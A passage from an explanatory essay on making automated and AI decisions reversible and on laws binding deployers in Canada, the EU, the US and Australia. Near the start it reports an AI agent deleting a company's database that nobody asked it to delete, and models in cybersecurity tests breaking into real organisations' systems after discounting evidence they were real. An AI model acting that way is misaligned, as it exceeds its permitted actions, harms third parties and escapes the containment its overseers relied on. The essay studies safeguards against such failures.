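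Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletion commands from programs. It already knew that these commands took effect without a delay. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Immediate deletion may have been reasonable when nearly all such commands came from scripts that engineers had written and tested, but it became much more dangerous once customers gave agents the same access.

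PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The agent was wrong to delete something nobody had asked it to delete, but a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the damage, and a delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse.

Both kinds of fault also occurred in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Testers had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and in four incidents the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic also judged the models' conduct misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. A working barrier would have contained the models whatever their conduct. The testers evidently believed they had one, so they were overconfident about the safeguard rather than the system. They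 could have checked it beforehand by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test.

### Making decisions reversible by default

Railway's change makes the same command less dangerous without making the agent any more reliable. Deployers can make many decisions less dangerous in this way, most simply by delaying their effect. As with a veto, the action goes ahead if nobody objects, so the delay has to last long enough for someone to notice. Two days is usually enough to notice that a company's live database has disappeared, but it may be too short for an archive that staff open once a quarter. A claimant who is in hospital may need more than a month to answer a letter.

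For benefits, the equivalent is to keep paying while officials review a claim. Suppose an office flags 1,000 families who each receive £100 a month, takes two months to review them, and finds that 15 per cent of the flags were right. Continuing to pay everyone during the review would cost the office £30,000 for the 150 families who weren't entitled to the money, whereas suspending everyone would withhold £170,000 from the 850 families who were entitled to it.

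The comparison changes if most flags are right, although a missed payment will usually hurt a poor family more than the same sum hurts the state. Continuing to pay also carries a risk for claimants, because someone who loses the review may owe more. An office can reduce this risk by reviewing claims quickly and not reclaiming money paid during its own delays. If the dispute is over a debt, the office can postpone collection until the claimant has had a chance to appeal.

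Backups are the last resort when a system has destroyed data. They should be out of the system's reach, unlike the ones on PocketOS's volume, and they must go back to before the damage began. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan can restore a live database to any point in the previous seven days. A customer who discovers that an agent began corrupting records eight days ago can't restore a clean copy this way. Backups also can't undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked file.

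### From trading to benefits and targeting

Trading suits these safeguards unusually well because computers can add up a firm's orders in real time and a bad position shows up within seconds. In other fields, the deployer has to find something it can measure before the harm appears.

| | Trading | Benefits | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible hard limit | Total value of orders | Number of debt notices sent each week | No strikes on buildings that staff haven't recently checked |
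| First sign of trouble | Prices and positions, within seconds | Complaints and appeals, after weeks or months | Reports of civilian deaths, often disputed |
| What remains after a stop | Shares the firm must sell | Debts and missed payments to correct | Deaths and injuries |

A benefit office that waits for appeals before stopping its program could send out tens of thousands of wrong notices. It could instead check 100 random notices each week before posting any, and automatically hold the whole batch if more than an agreed number were wrong. The magnet effect is a smaller worry here because claimants have no reason to rush before a halt, but managers with savings targets might try to push cases through before a limit takes effect.

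In targeting, an emergency stop triggered by evidence of harm comes too late for the first victims. Limits are more useful before a strike. For example, software can hold back a fixed target until somebody has recorded a check of a recent image. Such a block would be much harder to ignore than the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the strike on Minab. An army can also run silent trials on images of places it does not intend to attack. A staged release is harder to justify, because even a small first stage may kill people by mistake.

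### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is safe only if shutting the system down does less harm than leaving it on. A Patriot battery that shuts down during a missile attack leaves the people it protects exposed. Its crew might do better to switch it from automatic to semi-automatic mode, but if several missiles arrive at once, even that could lead to deaths. Commanders have to weigh these risks before an attack, because a crew with a minute to act won't have time.

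Stopping only the harmful function is often safer than stopping everything. A benefit office should be able to stop its program from issuing debts while still paying claimants. A trading firm should be able to block new orders from a faulty program but still cancel those already sent and sell unwanted shares by other means. This takes preparation, because a firm that trades through a single system may have no other means.

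Staff also have to be able to take over when a program is switched off. An office that has dismissed its clerks can't switch off the program that approves new claims without leaving applicants unpaid, so it may keep using a program it knows is faulty. Cutting staff soon after a launch can therefore make the handover irreversible, even if every decision the program makes is easy to correct.

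## Laws that bind deployers, and how far they are followed

Careful deployers may adopt caps, trials and delays voluntarily, but those that expect claimants or civilians to bear the losses have little reason to. This is the usual argument for requiring these precautions by law. The effect of a legal duty depends on who has to act, whether they must act before the handover or only after someone complains, and what happens to them if they don't.

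### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to grade an automated system before they use it, partly by how reversible its effects are. The directive covers programs that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data, so it would cover a system like Robodebt. It also applies when a system only assists and an official makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

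| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Who makes the final decision | Outside experts consulted | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may | None | None |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | The system may | At least one | None |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

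These requirements come from the directive's 2023 text. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal survey from November 2026, still describes a final human decision as required at the two highest levels, but it too cites the 2023 text.

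Suppose a department wants a program to cancel benefits when travel records suggest that a claimant has emigrated. If the department can restore a wrongly cancelled benefit within days, the effects fit Level II and the program may cancel benefits by itself. If an appeal takes six months, some claimants will have lost their homes by the time they win, so the effects of the same program fit Level III and a person has to make each decision. This usefully gives a department that wants to automate more a reason to speed up its corrections.

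In practice, a questionnaire sets the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and a system needs at least 51 per cent of those points to reach Level III. The questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, are worth at most 52 points. A system with the worst answer to all of these and no points elsewhere would score 31 per cent and reach only Level II. A real benefit system would score more points for using personal data, but irreversible harm alone can't trigger the requirement for a human decision.

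Good safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation gets 15 per cent off its risk score, so a system that scored 58 per cent would drop to 49 per cent, from Level III to Level II. The department may then omit the human decision, which is odd if that decision matters more than the safeguard that earned the discount.

The most worrying instruction is that officials should choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has never studied how long a wrong cancellation affects people could then get a lower risk score than one that has studied it and found lasting harm.

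### How many Canadian departments comply

Departments must publish their assessments before a system goes into use, so missing ones are fairly easy to spot. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported that the only assessment published early on was the Treasury Board's own, and that the defence department had failed to do one. In 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported a total of 18, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August.

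In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, which lists 409. Most may not need an assessment, because the directive covers only decisions about people's rights and interests. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use and that the register contains little information about the staff who work with them, their training or how they handle uncertainty. Nobody can therefore use the register to work out how many assessments are missing.

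The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out to "increase and verify" compliance, and proposed that a senior official sign a summary of how each system meets the rules before the system launches. A draft of the new wording, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would also make departments record complaints and the occasions when staff overrule a system. Those records would help show whether human approval works. According to *SCITUS* (2026), existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive, so any audit of the results would be very recent.

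The Treasury Board can impose penalties under Canada's financial administration law, but none of these accounts mentions a department that received one.

### Europe's right against purely automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies more on the person affected. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the last exception, a parliament can still permit automated decisions about benefits.

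In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in Article 22, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Deployers had seemed able to avoid the article by having a clerk approve the machine's answer. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. A bank then refused the loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the person would have had no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could claim that it hadn't decided anything.

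The same reasoning could apply to a benefit office whose clerks accept nearly every fraud flag. The office's own logs would be the best evidence of this. But a claimant can complain only once she suspects that a machine made the decision, and by then the office is already using the system.

Courts and regulators do enforce the rule. In April 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled that Uber had used automated decisions to dismiss drivers, and that the staff involvement it cited was little more than symbolic. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated rejections of credit card applications. These cases show that regulators and courts can treat a decision as automated even if staff formally approved it, but they don't show how many deployers break the rule unnoticed. NL Digital Government reported in July 2025 that the Dutch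 regulator had published guidance on meaningful human intervention to clarify the standard.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a prohibition that has limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states left out the change. The draft was not final, but Article 22 appears to be unchanged so far. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that allows automated decisions more widely, with safeguards such as a right to human review.

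### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act goes further by giving deployers duties before anyone complains. Its "high-risk" category includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, cancel or reclaim essential benefits. Deployers of such systems will have to:

- give the job of oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk;
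- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Before first using the system, public bodies and some private firms, such as those that score people's credit, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs.

Yet the AI Act might not have covered Robodebt. It defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, and it isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt divided annual earnings by 26, which is such a rule. Canada's wider definition suits this problem better, since a simple program can issue a wrong debt notice as easily as a complicated one.

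These duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of compliance. The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to set fixed dates, according to Digital Policy Alert. The duties for benefits and similar uses now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The nearest evidence comes from a Dutch trial of a similar assessment. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that public bodies share their work, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. Sharing would save time, but it could spread one municipality's mistaken assessment to all of them.

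### A deadline for American agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for US federal agencies, told them in April 2025 to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI (memorandum M-25-21). According to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, the term covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

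The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. According to the National Law Review, an agency must stop or pause any high-impact use that lacks them, and must publish any waivers with its reasons. As written, this rule is stronger than most of those discussed so far, because continuing to use a system without the safeguards is itself a breach.

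Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. Soon after, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported how they had responded, using public inventories and replies from some of the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The deadline seems to have had some effect on at least these two agencies.

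Results were weaker at other agencies. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no established appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had not published updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to identify people from photographs. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown, but agencies had known the deadline for a year and had faced similar requirements since 2024.

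Some agencies reclassified systems, and the safeguards then no longer applied to those systems. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant doesn't usually decide anyone's rights. But agencies classify their own systems, and reclassifying a system is easier than testing it. Hardly any agency used a waiver, which would have drawn attention to the missing safeguards.

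FedScoop relied mostly on agencies' own reports. A completed field shows only that someone wrote an answer, and checking whether the safeguard works would take an independent test. The article describes no penalty for agencies that missed the deadline. The memorandum is also an instruction within the executive branch, so a person harmed by a breach would normally have to sue under another law.

### Weapons rules and targeting software

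M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. The Pentagon has its own rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version requires realistic testing and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

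Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, with a crew able to intervene, would probably qualify. The exemption is understandable because a missile attack may leave no time for separate approvals, but Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 show that a defensive system can need as much scrutiny as an offensive one. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. No public list shows which weapons have passed, failed or skipped the review, so outsiders can't judge compliance.

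The Maven Smart System falls outside this definition for a different reason. Maven can suggest a building and supply its coordinates, but it doesn't fire. An officer approves the target, and a separate missile flies to it without selecting anything. Directive 3000.09 covers what a weapon does after a person activates it, whereas the mistake at Minab happened before the launch.

The law of war requires commanders to verify their targets, whatever software they use. That duty applies to each attack and doesn't require anyone to test the software before an army adopts it. The EU's AI Act doesn't require such testing either for systems used only for military purposes, which it excludes.

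The court's reasoning about SCHUFA suggests one way to close this gap. If officers rely heavily on a program's recommendations, the military could treat those recommendations as part of the decision and require a review before using the program. It would be hard to decide how much reliance should call for one, since almost every modern strike depends on some software.

### Australia after Robodebt

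Australia's Royal Commission recommended a general legal framework for automated government decisions. The government supported the idea and consulted on it, but no such framework appears to have become law. Parliament has enacted narrower changes.

The main law is a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, which takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the act, including federal agencies, must explain in their privacy policies which kinds of personal information their programs use to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The amendment would have required disclosure that a program was using tax records to calculate debts, but it would not have required anyone to test the calculation or stop using it.

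Parliament also replaced the tribunal that hears benefit appeals. The new one, which opened in October 2024, must publish rulings that reach significant legal conclusions. If this rule had applied in March 2017, other claimants could have cited the ruling against averaging.

Agencies have been slow to follow existing transparency rules. A government policy required most of them to publish a statement about their use of AI by the end of February 2025, but only 60 per cent of those covered did so on time, according to the law firm Mallesons. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) described many statements as hard to find or uninformative. DTA (2026), the government's digital agency, has since set up a central register of the statements.

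The information regulator examined 23 agencies' websites in October 2025. Four disclosed that they used automated decision-making, nine mentioned it without confirming whether they used it, and ten did not mention it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Services Australia, which succeeded the department behind Robodebt, was one of the four that disclosed its use. Some of the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose.

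### What happens to deployers who break the rules

| Rule | Who must act | When | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Senior official responsible for the programme | Before launch, then at regular reviews | Internal government sanctions |
| GDPR Article 22 | Organisation that controls the data | Whenever it makes such a decision | Fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover; compensation |
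| AI Act, from December 2027 | Deployer | Before first use and during use | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaching the oversight duties |
| M-25-21 | Federal agency | Before use, and by April 2026 for existing systems | The agency must stop using the system |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon officials and commanders | Before development and before fielding | Refusal of approval |
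| Australia's Privacy Act | Organisation using the program | From 10 December 2026 | Investigation and possible civil penalties |

The turnover figure applies to companies when it is higher than the fixed sum. Each EU country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so the largest penalties may not apply to a benefit office. Canada's directive, M-25-21 and Directive 3000.09 apply only to governments' own systems. They rely heavily on one part of the state to discipline another, and the published record contains far more missed deadlines than penalties.

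### Would making deployers pay help?

Supporters of liability argue that deployers will be more careful if they have to compensate the people they harm. Sceptics reply that someone who is sure a system will work doesn't expect to pay. Both are partly right, as the worked example from the section on formal models shows. In that example, a bad system causes a permanent loss of 200. A trial would expose it, but would reduce a good system's gain by a tenth.

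Having to pay the full 200 would stop the deployer that had shifted most of the loss to others, but not the overconfident one, which puts the chance of success at 0.97. That deployer would run the trial only if it expected a failure to cost it more than about 323, or 1.6 times the harm. Extra damages could therefore restrain a moderately overconfident deployer, but for one that is 99.9 per cent sure of success, damages would have to be about 50 times the harm.

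Higher damages also delay some good launches. Suppose a failure costs the deployer 330. A deployer that correctly puts the chance of success at 0.96 would now run a trial first, although launching immediately would be slightly better for everyone (88 against 86.4). The unnecessary trial loses 1.6, while stopping the overconfident deployer gains 53 if the true chance is 0.7. In this example, society should accept many unnecessary trials to prevent one bad launch. The balance would be different for a medical system that could save lives during the months a trial takes.

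Compulsory insurance might work better than very high damages, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk. If an insurer thinks the chance of failure is 0.3, it will charge at least 60 to cover a loss of 200. The deployer that puts the chance of success at 0.97 then values an immediate launch at 37 and the trial at 87.3, so it runs the trial even though its own estimate hasn't changed. This depends on the insurer's estimate being better than the deployer's, which is doubtful for a new kind of system with few past failures to study.

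Liability does not always make deployers careful. Knight Capital bore nearly all of its own loss, yet it had launched without checking its servers. Liability is even weaker for governments, because taxpayers pay the compensation, often long after the responsible officials have left. Robodebt's largest settlement came more than ten years after the Cabinet committee considered the scheme. Holding officials personally responsible would affect them more directly, but it could also encourage them to avoid written warnings, as some of Robodebt's officials did.

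Evidence from medicine suggests that liability can slow or encourage useful technology. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that new patents for medical implants fell sharply after companies that supplied implant materials suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. But Galasso and Luo (2017) found that American states that limited the liability of healthcare providers had fewer new patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Patents are only a rough measure of useful inventions, and neither study measured whether patients were better off.

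European law is moving towards making developers liable. The Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a revised product liability law applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects that cause death, injury or damage to property or data. It generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly cancelled benefit. A deployer that used sound software for the wrong purpose usually isn't liable under this law unless it had substantially modified the software.

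No study appears to have measured whether any of these rules prevented a premature handover. Researchers could use the American deadline to find out, by comparing the later error rates of systems that agencies tested to meet it and similar systems that agencies reclassified and left untested.
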